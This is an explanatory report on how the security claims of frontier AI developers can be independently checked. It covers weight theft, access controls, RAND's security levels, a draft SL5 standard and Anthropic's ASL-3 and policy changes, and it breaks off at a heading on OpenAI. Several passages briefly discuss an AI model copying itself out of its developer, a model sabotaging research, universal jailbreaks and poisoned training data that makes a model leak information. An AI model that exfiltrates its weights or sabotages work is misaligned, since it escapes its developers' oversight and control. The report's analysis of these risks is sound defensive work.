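# Self-Reported Security at Frontier AI Companies and How It Can Be Independently Verified

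## What a security claim covers and who can check it

Frontier developers are companies, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, that build AI models at or near the current limit of capability. They publish statements about their own security, for example that they guard their models against theft, that few employees can access the models, or that particular safeguards are in place. The companies hold almost all the evidence for these statements, so a customer or regulator usually has little to go on beyond the statement itself. How much a reader can rely on a statement depends on its scope (which copies of the model, on whose machines, over what period), whether it describes an intention or a result, and whether anyone outside the company has checked it.

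### Weights, theft and misuse

The asset at risk is usually a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer. The US research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts about protecting weights from theft. It describes weights as the end product of costly data, algorithms and computing power, and cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimated that running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Prices have changed since, but a thief still avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model.

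Most people use a model by sending text to the developer's servers and getting text back, without access to the weights. If a customer misuses the model by getting it to help with a cyberattack, the developer can still block the request or close the account. The developer can do neither after the weights are stolen. To run the model, the thief needs only computers and the model's architecture (the arrangement of its calculations), which RAND thinks an attacker might infer from the weights themselves. Anthropic makes the same distinction in describing ASL-3, a tier of safeguards for more capable models. It classifies filters on the model's inputs and outputs as deployment safeguards and treats the protection of weights as a separate category. Good results for deployment safeguards are not evidence that the weights are secure, or the reverse.

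The distinction is less clear when a customer uses a model's outputs to copy it, either by training an imitation on its answers (distillation) or by trying to calculate its weights. RAND's experts disagreed about how hard the calculation is, with opinions ranging from very easy to obviously infeasible. Researchers with ordinary customer access have recovered one component of several OpenAI models, the embedding matrices.

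### Where the copies are, and who can reach them

A frontier model exists in many copies. RAND identifies five settings that need protection: training, research on the trained model, the company's internal use, the public service, and on-premises deployment, where another organisation runs the model on its own machines. Training clusters save intermediate versions of the weights, called checkpoints, which can remain in storage after they are no longer needed. Inference servers hold working copies to serve customers. Many of these machines belong to cloud providers, whose staff control the buildings and the hardware. Researchers make temporary copies and forget them, and backups may be stored in places the security team has never listed.

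Other industries have lost data this way. Someone stole a laptop on which a US Department of Veterans Affairs employee kept records on 17.5 million people, and attackers reached Uber's user data through backups in a less protected environment. A developer's claim about "our weights" can therefore be accurate for the servers behind the product but wrong for an old checkpoint.

An access control decides who may do what with a file or system. It checks a person's identity, compares it with a list of permissions, and normally records the attempt. A developer can also let staff use model weights without being able to copy them out. RAND's example is a server that accepts any code from authorised researchers but returns at most 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, extracting a one-terabyte model would take about 285 years. Because compressed or partial copies may still work, RAND advises designers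 to assume an effective size at least ten times smaller. At a tenth of the size, extraction would take nearly three decades. RAND's experts argued heatedly over such limits, which some thought incredibly useful and others thought ineffective and ruinous for legitimate work. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes a preliminary version that caps the flow of data out of the environments that hold weights.

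Insider risk comes from people with legitimate access, including employees, contractors and a supplier's technicians. Some steal for money, out of conviction or under threat, but a large share of the harm comes from mistakes. RAND points out that a spy can pose as whatever the employee would sympathise with. Access controls also treat an outsider with a stolen login as an insider. Two-person approval addresses both cases, because one bribed engineer or one stolen login is no longer enough.

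Which insiders a security claim covers depends on its wording. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a policy in which Anthropic committed to mitigating "basic insider risk", meaning risk from insiders without access to systems that process weights. The standard excluded insiders who had such access or could request it for a limited time. These employees have the most direct route to the weights, although two-person approval, one of more than 100 controls Anthropic lists, does constrain them.

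### Five kinds of statement

Two-person approval for access to weights is a useful example because it is easy to picture and a company can make at least five different statements about it.

Some security claims are promises, such as "We will require two people to approve access." Public promises about weights date from July 2023, when seven companies told the White House that they would invest in "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards" for unreleased weights, according to the text in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents (*Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). JD Supra's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* gives fuller wording, which adds that companies would limit access to people whose jobs require it. Sixteen companies repeated the investment pledge at the Seoul summit in May 2024, according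 to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

Anyone can confirm from the published text that a company made a promise. Checking whether the company kept it is possible only if the promise is specific enough to be broken. For example, a single access with only one approval breaks a two-person rule, but almost any spending satisfies a pledge to invest. *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), an Associated Press report published by PBS, noted that the 2023 commitments also did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

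**A design claim**, such as "Our system requires two approvals," can be checked against the written policy and a map of every route to the weights. A reviewer wants to know whether the requester can count as one of the approvers, which copies the rule covers, and what happens if the approval service goes down overnight. RAND names three ways around such a rule: a built-in override, direct access to the underlying files, and a software flaw. It also recommends that two people approve changes to sensitive code, since otherwise one engineer could rewrite the rule alone. For copying the full weights, it recommends that several people, including a senior executive, approve each instance and fix the number of copies in advance.

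**An installed control.** To verify a claim such as "Two-person approval is in place," someone has to inspect the settings on the live systems and try to get in with one approval, on the research cluster and the backup store as well as on the main servers. A design document is not enough, because companies do write policies and then fail to implement them, a failure RAND treats as an attack route. The result holds only for the day of the test, since an administrator can change a setting the next morning.

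A company may claim that **a control worked over time**, for example that nobody reached the weights between January and June without two approvals. Auditors call this operating effectiveness. The evidence is a complete list of accesses in the period, matched against the approvals. The list cannot come only from the approval tool, because an engineer who went around the tool would leave no trace in it. The reviewer also needs records from the storage system itself, in a form that administrators cannot edit, and an account of every emergency override. Legal, operations and compliance staff sometimes hold what RAND's experts called "break glass" access, an emergency route past the normal defences. The quality of the approvals also matters, because a colleague who approves every request within seconds adds very little security, even if the log shows every required approval.

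An **outcome claim** is a statement such as "We have detected no theft." It is often the weakest kind of security claim, even though it sounds like the strongest, because its value depends on the chance that the company would have noticed a theft. Suppose, for illustration, that the prior chance of a theft was one in ten. If monitoring would catch nine thefts in ten, a clean record lowers that chance to about 1 per cent. If monitoring would catch only one in ten, the chance falls to about 9 per cent. RAND reports that most advanced, persistent attackers stay inside a network for years before discovery, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they know about never become public. A company therefore has to support an outcome claim with evidence of how well it detects theft, such as the results of exercises in which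 its own team tries to smuggle weights out and sees whether an alarm goes off.

None of these statements implies the others. A company may break a good rule for months without a theft, or enforce it perfectly and still have its model weights stolen through a supplier.

### Attestation, verification, audit and certification

The credibility of a security claim depends on who vouches for it. A self-attestation is an organisation's own statement that it meets a security requirement. Sometimes an officer signs it under penalty for false statements, which is a reason for the officer to be careful but doesn't give the reader any new evidence.

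Verification means checking whether a stated claim is true. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from evaluation, which measures or characterises a system or an organisation and doesn't need a claim to start from. The audits it proposes for AI companies combine the two. Independent outsiders with access to non-public information check a company's claims and judge its practices against a standard. For two-person approval, verification would establish whether two people approved each access. Auditors would also judge whether two is enough, whether the right two people hold the power, and whether the rule covers the copies that matter. Testing only the public product can be useful, but it is not an audit in this sense.

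Certification is a statement by an accredited body that an organization met a standard within a defined scope. The body shares its conclusion but usually keeps the evidence private, so readers have to find out whether the scope included the systems that hold model weights. A genuine certificate may cover a company's office network but not its training cluster.

### Why the developer knows more, and what tempts it

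A customer cannot tell from using a model how well its weights are secured, because the model gives the same answers whether they are well protected or stored on somebody's laptop. Regulators see the documents that a company supplies or that the law lets them demand. Rivals see roughly what customers see and also hear industry gossip. Brundage and colleagues observe that most outside assessments of AI rely on public information and public products. When developers do grant deeper access, they negotiate each contract individually and can substantially influence the timing, the scope and what the assessor publishes.

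A developer can make an inaccurate security claim without being dishonest, because its own knowledge also has gaps. A forgotten checkpoint, for example, will be missing from both the security team's inventory and the public statement. Brundage and colleagues warn of groupthink, in which members of a close-knit team stop voicing doubts.

There are still reasons to expect developers to overstate their security. Strong security claims help them sell to governments and large firms and may help them hold off regulation. Many developers have also published safety frameworks, policies that link a model's capabilities to required safeguards, so admitting that a safeguard is missing can mean delaying a release. Strict controls also slow research. RAND notes that popular tools for debugging models and studying their inner workings need full access to the weights, which its recommended interfaces would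 prevent.

Developers have a strong commercial motive to protect model weights, their most valuable property, but only up to the point where the company's own losses justify the cost. The public might want more protection than that if a stolen model could help someone attack a power grid. A company can also want to protect its weights without wanting to report candidly on its security. Brundage and colleagues describe the market effect as adverse selection: careful companies pay for real safeguards, careless ones make similar claims for less, and buyers who cannot tell them apart have no reason to pay for the difference.

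### Secrecy and proof

Publishing everything would give outsiders the information they need to check a company's security claims, but it would create a worse problem by helping attackers. A foreign intelligence service could try to recruit the people named as approving access to weights. A thief who knew the alarm threshold could copy the weights slowly enough to stay below it. RAND recommends that companies hide the locations of their honeypots (decoy files that raise an alarm when opened) even from most employees.

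These reasons do not apply to every detail. An attacker would gain little from knowing that a rule requires two approvers, which categories of system it covers or how many emergency overrides occurred last year, but a reader would learn a good deal. The Seoul commitments call for companies to be transparent except where disclosure would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree "disproportionate to the societal benefit". Even then, companies should share more with trusted actors such as their home governments. The text names nobody other than the company to decide when an exception applies, and outsiders cannot tell whether disclosing a confidential gap would be dangerous or only embarrassing.

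The usual solution is to have an intermediary check the claim. Brundage and colleagues note that companies already give financial auditors, potential buyers and penetration testers controlled access to confidential information. They suggest a similar arrangement in which a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material on site under a strict non-disclosure agreement, the board and in some cases a regulator receive the full report, and the public gets a summary or a redacted version.

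Relying on an auditor mostly shifts the problem of trust, because the public must now believe the auditor. An auditor with privileged access to the network also gives attackers another account to steal. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a system can make even an accurate finding misleading within days or weeks. They want every finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire when those conditions change.

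## Security levels and maturity scores

A claim that model weights are secure means little without specifying which attackers they are secure against. In 2024 RAND proposed five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the strongest class of attacker that a system at that level is likely to stop. Other common scales grade maturity, which is how complete, documented and repeatable an organisation's security practices are. A company can get very different results depending on which kind of scale it uses to score itself.

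### How RAND built the levels

RAND first compiled 38 attack vectors, techniques that could bring a thief closer to a model's weights, and sorted them into nine categories. The vectors range from cracking passwords and exploiting out-of-date software to bribing staff, planting a job candidate and seizing the building by military force. RAND included a vector if it found a real attack that had used it, or if several experts said it had been used in attacks that never became public. It also included vectors that most of the experts who commented considered new but likely, among them several AI-specific techniques.

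RAND then defined five classes of attacker, OC1 to OC5 (OC for operational capacity), by the people, time and money behind a single operation. For each of the 190 pairs of vector and attacker class, experts rated the attack's feasibility from 1 (low) to 5 (high). They had to assume the target was an average technology company with only basic defences, and to consider whether the attacker would accept the cost and risk. An attack counted as a success if it moved the attacker closer to the weights, even if it didn't reach them.

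The scores are less precise than a five-point scale implies. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. RAND describes the results as a "center of mass" of opinion, and it disregarded any view that documented attacks contradicted. Fourteen of the 32 experts were senior staff at frontier AI companies, who knew the systems well but also had an interest in how demanding the standards would be.

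Each level has a benchmark, a list of the minimum measures that RAND thinks a system needs to reach it. A measure against a particular vector goes into the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on that vector. The three weaker classes of attacker scored 1 on eight vectors where OC4 or OC5 scored higher, so only the top two levels need defences against those vectors. RAND revised the lists through several rounds of expert comment, so the final benchmarks don't depend on the scores alone.

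| Level | Attackers it should stop | Size of one operation | Some measures the benchmark adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights stored only on servers, logs of all sensitive interactions, external reviews |
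| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but real access | Interfaces that resist copying, approval by several people, an insider-threat programme |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | Hardware limits on output, weights encrypted even while in use |
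| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Weight storage on a completely isolated network, formal verification of key hardware |

The levels are cumulative, but the steps between them are uneven. SL2 mostly consists of ordinary good practice applied everywhere. Its threat model leaves out insiders, although RAND counts them among the biggest risks for a system at that level. SL3 covers both insiders and organised criminals, because defending against either group costs about the same. At SL4, designers can no longer trust software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points, so they may have to change how they set up data centres.

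### How firmly RAND holds the benchmarks

RAND says its benchmarks are not a complete standard or a compliance regime, and it expects to correct them. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, argued over details at SL3, and disagreed about fundamentals at SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. A claim to have reached SL2 therefore rests on a fairly settled list of measures, but experts could disagree about whether a company had reached SL4.

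The definitions are also cautious. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" the corresponding class of attacker, but the definitions don't quantify "likely". SL5 requires only that a system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most operations by the top class of attacker. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 out of reach and thought companies would probably need help from national security agencies to achieve it.

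If the threat estimates are wrong, RAND expects them to be too low, partly because so many state attacks stay secret. Capable states probably also use techniques that outsiders haven't seen. Estimates based on cost can be too low as well. A state that already owns a way to run code through the Chrome browser can use it again for far less than the $500,000 it might cost to buy or develop, so the initial price can make such attacks seem less likely than they are.

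### Know-how as a separate asset

A rival that cannot get the weights may still want the methods used to produce them. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extend RAND's scale to these methods, which include training techniques, model designs and ways to run models more cheaply. They consulted 20 experts and identified 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories. Six of the vectors are new: surveillance from outside the premises, surveillance from inside, looking over someone's shoulder, drawing an employee out in conversation, former employees, and poisoned training data that prepares a model to leak information.

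A company can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but know-how is spread across laptops, chat messages and researchers' heads. Participants in the study pointed out that someone could give away a major idea in conversation at a party. Limits on outgoing data help protect a terabyte of weights but do little to stop someone describing an idea in two sentences. The experts rated several attack vectors as feasible even for amateurs, including exposed passwords, misconfigured systems and former employees, because these rely on the defender's mistakes rather than the attacker's skill.

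Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore rely mainly on compartmentalisation, dividing knowledge so that few people hold all of it. At the second insight security level (ISL2), this is an informal habit of telling only the teams that need to know. ISL3 adds formal compartments with lists of authorised people, and ISL4 separates the compartments cryptographically. At ISL5, nobody may work across the top compartments or do sensitive work remotely, and the benchmark includes on-site living quarters. The experts disagreed more about whether protecting the know-how was worth the disruption than about whether such measures would work.

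A company might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its know-how. Saying that it "operates at level 4" would then be true of its weights but badly misleading about its know-how.

### The draft SL5 standard

RAND's SL5 benchmark sets a goal, and a cross-industry group called the SL5 Task Force has started to write the engineering requirements for meeting it. In March 2026, the group published a preliminary draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The group wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. The draft covers only the measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and specialised chips, and presents them as additions to NIST SP 800-53, a large US government catalogue of security controls.

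In the proposed design, a company develops and runs its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connections. Inside that network, smaller "weight enclaves" hold the systems that access the weights directly. Only tested and cryptographically signed code may run in an enclave, and a physical limit on outgoing bandwidth should prevent theft even if the other defences fail. Larger transfers must be made on encrypted physical media. According to the draft, this may make it infeasible to train one model across several distant sites, because the enclaves could not exchange data fast enough.

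Other parts depend on technology or legal powers that companies don't yet have. Thiergart and colleagues find gaps in current AI chips. For example, memory isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell relies on the host computer's processor, and commercial chip makers do not plan for physical attacks. The draft leaves open whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help. It requires companies to screen incoming data for content designed to corrupt a model, but says nobody can yet do this reliably against a sophisticated attacker.

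Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report, writes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI systems and defend them against a top-priority state operation. The Institute for Security and Technology writes in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that, on the current path, AI will likely automate much of AI research before anyone reaches SL5.

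Even at the highest security level, a company could follow the draft and still judge its own compliance. The building rules come from the US government's standard for rooms that hold highly classified intelligence, but the company's own chief security officer or site security manager accredits the rooms. An internal sensitivity grade replaces the government security clearance, and the company decides which models need SL5 protection. The acknowledged contributors include security leaders from Anthropic and OpenAI, though they don't necessarily endorse all of the draft.

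### What maturity scales grade

The Cybersecurity Framework from NIST (2024), the US standards agency, has four tiers: Partial, Risk Informed, Repeatable and Adaptive. According to NIST's glossary entry *CSF Tier*, a tier describes how rigorously an organisation governs and manages its cybersecurity risk. NIST describes the lowest tier as informal and ad hoc and the highest as agile and continuously improving, and none of the four definitions mentions an attacker.

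Frameworks of this kind let each organisation set its own security requirements. RAND acknowledges that this can benefit a firm that mainly risks its own money, but warns that firms can differ widely on what robust security requires. Two AI companies could both describe themselves as Adaptive even though one has planned for criminals and the other for a foreign intelligence service. RAND's more prescriptive approach also has a weakness, because a security team may follow the list and miss a problem specific to its own systems.

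A capability maturity model applies the same idea to a particular area of practice. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) publishes one for "zero trust", an approach in which systems check every request for access, even one from inside the company's own network. RAND's benchmarks include the model's four stages as one item, with Traditional at SL1, Initial at SL2, Advanced at SL3 and Optimal at SL4. A company at the Optimal stage has therefore met one item in the SL4 benchmark, but it may still lack most of the others, which include hardware limits on data leaving the weight store, tests of employees' integrity and the vetting of investors.

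A company with a mature security process can still be breached by a strong attacker. For example, a company might install every software update within two days, keep records, investigate each delay and improve the process every quarter. An assessor would rightly grade that process highly. It would stop many criminals who rely on known flaws, but not an attacker who uses a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker has yet to discover and so has not fixed. RAND notes that capable attackers often find such flaws years before anyone reports them.

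Attackers also look for places that a good process doesn't reach. The breach of the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, and a fix for that flaw had existed for more than two years. Spyware infected the iPhones of staff at Kaspersky, a security company. RAND lists Google, Microsoft and several US intelligence agencies among the organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches. These cases show that spending and expertise don't guarantee protection against a determined attacker. RAND gives no maturity grades for the organisations, so the cases can't be used to work out how often mature firms fail.

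Conversely, a small laboratory with no written policies would score badly for maturity, but if it kept its only copy of a model on a disconnected machine in a locked room, the model could be hard to steal from abroad. That protection might not last if the one administrator who maintained it left. Maturity matters because it keeps controls working when staff and systems change, and RAND advises companies to have mature versions of one level's controls before they spend on the next.

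### Thirty-eight ways in

A simple calculation shows why security against many kinds of attack is so demanding. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a company has closed each of RAND's 38 vectors with a probability of 99 per cent, and that each is independent of the others. The probability that all 38 are closed is

0.99^38 ≈ 0.68

If a company has a 99 per cent chance of closing each of the 38 attack vectors, and the vectors are independent, it still has nearly a one in three chance of leaving at least one open. At 95 per cent per vector, the chance of closing all of them falls to 14 per cent. To be 95 per cent sure of closing all 38, the company would need about 99.87 per cent on each.

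The result is not the chance of a theft, because many vectors get an attacker only part of the way and real operations usually combine several. The probabilities also depend on the attacker, since a military takeover is a serious possibility only for a state. The number of vectors, 38, depends partly on how RAND grouped them. If RAND had listed fraudulent emails and fraudulent phone calls separately, the total would rise without any company becoming less safe.

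Averaging the scores for each vector would hide a single open one. For example, Company A might have completely closed 37 of 38 vectors but left an unprotected backup of its weights online, so an attacker who finds the backup doesn't need any other route. At Company B, each of the 38 vectors might have a 37 in 38 chance of being closed, or about 97.4 per cent. Both companies would average 97.4 per cent. If Company B's vectors are independent, there is a 36 per cent chance that all of them are closed, compared with zero for Company A.

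RAND likewise argues that extra investment against one category of attack doesn't make up for a gap in another. Any single total over many controls, such as the 110-point score that US defence contractors report, can hide such a gap, so readers need to see the least defended attack routes as well as the total.

In practice the vectors are not independent. One administrator's account may control the login system, the activity logs and the backups, so a single stolen password opens several routes. If each vector still has a 1 per cent chance of being open, the chance that all 38 are closed ranges from 62 per cent, if no two are ever open at the same time, to 99 per cent, if they only ever open together. A shared weakness can therefore make it more likely that every vector is closed, but when an attacker does exploit it, it opens several routes and may also disable the alarms.

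Dependence is more clearly harmful when an attacker has to get through several defences in turn. Suppose there are two layers and each fails one time in ten. Both would fail together one time in a hundred if they were independent, but could do so as often as one time in ten if the same administrator's account can switch off both. RAND asks for two independent layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If each of the eight failed independently one time in ten, all of them would fail together once in 100 million attempts, but that estimate isn't credible without knowing who can switch the layers off, who supplied them and what software they share.

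### What a company's own grade can establish

Despite these problems, a self-assigned level can be useful. It gives engineers, executives and regulators a common vocabulary, so that "secure against criminal groups but not against states" means roughly the same thing to all of them. Some AI companies refer to the levels in their safety frameworks, and outsiders have used them to estimate how secure companies are.

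The benchmarks also help expose gaps. A company that compares itself with the SL3 list may find, for example, that it has no insider-threat programme. If it discloses this gap, outsiders can usually believe it, because a company has little reason to invent a weakness. The list also helps companies set priorities. RAND recommends completing one level before investing in the next, except for higher-level work that takes years and has to start early.

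A positive grade is harder to interpret because "We are at SL3" could mean that the company has installed the measures in the benchmark, or that it believes its systems would stop a criminal group. Either can be true without the other. The company also needs to say what the grade covers. RAND allows companies to reach the same goal by different means, which is sensible engineering but lets a company explain away a missing control.

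A company's own grade also doesn't show that its controls work. RAND's benchmarks require external reviews from SL2 upwards. SL3 adds an elite outside team that attacks the system with access to its design and code, and SL4 adds repeated attempts to smuggle weights out. A company that has never had an outside review therefore falls short of the SL2 benchmark, whatever other controls it has. If it has had one, the results are better evidence that the controls work than the grade is.

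### Attackers equipped with AI

RAND's feasibility scores describe 2024, and RAND warned that some could change substantially. AI is an obvious reason they might. Nevo argues that AI models will increasingly help attackers with few resources, and that defenders will be slower to benefit. An attacker can try a new tool on the day it appears, but a company has to evaluate it, approve it and install it on critical systems without breaking them. Nevo doesn't measure this lag, but he does cite a rise in the share of companies using AI-powered security management, from 17 per cent in May 2023 to 55 per cent in August 2024.

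The definitions of the security levels can stay the same even if AI makes attackers more capable, because each level is defined by the capability of the operations it protects against. If an amateur with $1,000 and a good model can do what once took ten professionals several months, that amateur now counts as an OC3 attacker. SL2 would still mean protection against OC2, but fewer real attackers would be that weak, so a company that hadn't changed its security would be protected against a smaller share of them.

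The benchmarks would have to change if AI made weaker attackers more capable, because RAND's rule is that a defence becomes necessary at a lower level once a weaker class of attacker can carry out the attack it protects against. If AI made it easy to find zero-days, for example, SL2 or SL3 would need measures now reserved for higher levels. AI probably does less for an attacker who needs to bribe a technician or break into a building, so the lists of defences would not all shift together. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce the 2024 attacker classes with the same headcounts and budgets, even though a given budget may now buy much more capability.

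AI can also increase the number of attempts. RAND's scores refer to a single operation. If an operation has a 1 per cent chance of success, a hundred independent attempts have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Automation could make that many attempts practical, at least for attacks that need no human on site.

The estimates also depend on the target's value, because the scores include the attacker's willingness to bear the cost. Thiergart and colleagues expect states to have strong incentives to steal models that can automate AI research. An operation that was too expensive when the target was a chatbot model might be worth it for one of these models, even if the attacker were no more skilled.

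The AI model may be the attacker. RAND's OC3 class includes insiders, but its examples are people, such as a disgruntled employee or a senior researcher. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that tries to copy itself out of the company as a distinct form of insider threat. They think that defences against state attackers would cover much of the risk, but leave measures aimed at such models to later revisions. Until those measures exist, a company that grades itself against human insiders has to show separately what its AI agents can reach.

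## What AI developers report about their own security

Frontier developers describe their security in safety frameworks, reports on particular safeguards, system cards for new models, and blog posts. These documents show which attackers a company has planned for and which controls it says it has installed, but they contain very little about how well the controls have worked. Anthropic and OpenAI have both changed their approach since 2025. Anthropic has replaced its requirements for future models with public goals, while OpenAI now writes mostly about containing its own models and much less about stopping thieves.

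### Anthropic's ASL-3 report

Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard in May 2025, when it released its model Claude Opus 4. The standard is for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but it could not rule it out. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the safeguards, which the company said it might switch off if the model turned out not to need them.

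The security half of the standard requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The attackers in scope are hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, ordinary employees, and state programmes that attack broadly without singling the company out. Anthropic excludes state programmes that target it specifically. It also excludes about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can build new attacks from zero-days. By RAND's definitions, this scope falls short of SL4, and it covers the criminal groups in SL3 but only some of the insiders.

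Anthropic describes two-person approval in more detail than its other security controls. An employee who needs access to model weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's permission at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. Company laptops run only approved software. Changes to the code that guards the weights need cryptographic signatures and, in some cases, extra reviews. Anthropic uses Claude to help review routine changes, mainly to less sensitive files. This saves time but gives the model a small part in the process that protects its own weights.

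Anthropic calls its limits on outgoing bandwidth more experimental. Like RAND's example of a server with capped output, they rely on the weights being large enough to take a long time to copy. A thief could copy a one-terabyte model in a little over two hours at one gigabit per second, but would need more than nine days at ten megabits per second. The limit helps if somebody notices the traffic and stops it before the copy is complete. In May 2025 Anthropic said it expected to reach, "over time", rates so low that even an attacker deep inside its systems would struggle to take the weights undetected, but it did not claim to have reached them yet. It reported that setting limits had already helped by forcing its engineers to find out what data was leaving and why. Anthropic gave no figure for the limit and treats the size of its models as confidential, so an outsider cannot work out how long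 a copy would take.

Some of the evidence in Anthropic's report is specific. The company had expected the standard to require 5 to 10 per cent of its staff to work on security, and it counted 5.2 per cent in security and related roles. Outside auditors examined the initial design and suggested important improvements, but Anthropic named neither the auditors nor the improvements. It also listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" as work still to do. This admission is useful because it means some people or systems could get around the controls. A reader would need to know how many exceptions and bypasses there were, and whether any gave access to the model weights.

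The security of model copies on other companies' machines depends on those companies. Anthropic requires partners that host its models to have equivalent controls, including approval for access, audit logs and protection against insiders. Its report does not describe how it checks that partners meet this requirement.

Outsiders can compare Anthropic's 2025 report with its earlier plans. The company's public log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026) includes a list of planned ASL-3 controls from October 2024 that the company called non-binding. The 2025 report, from seven months later, lists several of them as installed, including two-person approval, approved software on laptops and decoy files. It does not mention two others, a structured insider-threat programme and regular sweeps of offices for listening devices. Anthropic says the report leaves out some controls, so the comparison cannot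 show whether the company dropped these two, postponed them or chose not to discuss them.

### A narrower list of attackers

Anthropic activated the standard in May 2025 and changed its scope the same month. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". From 14 May, it excluded every insider who had or could request access to systems that process the weights, whether or not a state had compromised them.

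Anthropic explained the change in the policy's changelog, which its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reproduces. The weapons risk it was considering requires many people to have access to a model without effective safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak, a prompting method that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, was more likely than theft to cause this. Few employees could steal the weights, so in its view those employees added little to the risk. For models that automate AI research, it was worried about sabotage by the model itself, which doesn't require theft.

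The argument about jailbreaks is reasonable as a ranking of risks. The argument about the number of employees is weaker, because a single employee who published the weights would give a model without safeguards to anyone with enough computing power to run it. Two-person approval still applies to these insiders, but Anthropic can meet its standard without showing that this approval rule would stop them.

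### From required controls to public goals

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. Earlier versions committed it to keep the risk from its models at acceptable levels regardless of what other developers did. Anthropic now argues that this commitment could backfire, because if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research on the best models. It says this situation has not arisen yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

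Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force from 8 July 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the two differ widely on security. For models that could stand in for the world's few leading weapons specialists, or automate AI research, Anthropic recommends that developers have security roughly in line with RAND's SL4. For models that could automate research, it also recommends protection from insiders with the highest level of access, up to the chief executive. In the weapons case, Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of misuse. For automated research, it plans ambitious security projects, much more internal monitoring and public reporting. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the SL4 recommendation unilaterally.

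Anthropic still firmly promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. It also promises to delay development if it has clear evidence that it leads all its competitors on highly capable models. The delay would last until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks its lead is significant. If all its competitors have strong protections, it promises to match them. Anthropic itself judges whether it leads and whether all its competitors have strong protections, and it admits that it will often lack the information to be sure.

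The main source of new information is the Risk Report, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. Each report describes the safeguards in place, including security, and discusses how well they work. Anthropic promises either to follow this description or to track and report noteworthy departures from it. It can therefore weaken a control between reports without breaking the policy if it discloses the change later and tries hard to keep lasting changes from significantly raising the risk.

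Employees are in the best position to check these reports. At least 200 must receive the full text, and staff can anonymously report suspected breaches of the policy. The policy requires an outside review only when a heavily redacted report covers a model that has passed the threshold for automated research, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body at Anthropic, requests one. Reviewers must be experts in testing models for dangerous capabilities, but they don't need expertise in network security. A third party separately reviews each year whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but does not judge the results.

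Anthropic now sets out its targets for future security in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. In the policy, it describes the roadmap's contents as "not hard commitments but rather public goals", and it promises to grade its own progress in public. In the version with goals as of 5 May 2026, the company reports meeting one security goal. By 2 April, it had launched two research projects, one on "provable inference", which would verify what computation a model's servers had carried out, and one on a mock secure research environment. The goal only required starting the projects, so meeting it didn't yet make any weights safer.

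A second date slipped when Anthropic moved the deadline for the first phase of one project from 15 May to 30 September 2026, because it wanted the same staff to work on a broader programme of security improvements. It added that early discussions had made it sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. This is a significant change of view, since a year earlier it had presented its bandwidth limits as a step towards such networks. Both RAND's SL5 benchmark and the draft SL5 standard depend on isolated networks.

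Under the broader programme, Anthropic aims to make "a strong majority" of the improvements on a list by 1 July 2027. Someone with the whole list could check this more easily than a promise to invest in security, but the unfinished improvements could include the ones needed to prevent a theft. Anthropic also thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, before the programme's target date. It names several goals it expects to reach by early 2027, but completing this programme is not one of them.

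### OpenAI's requirements for High capability

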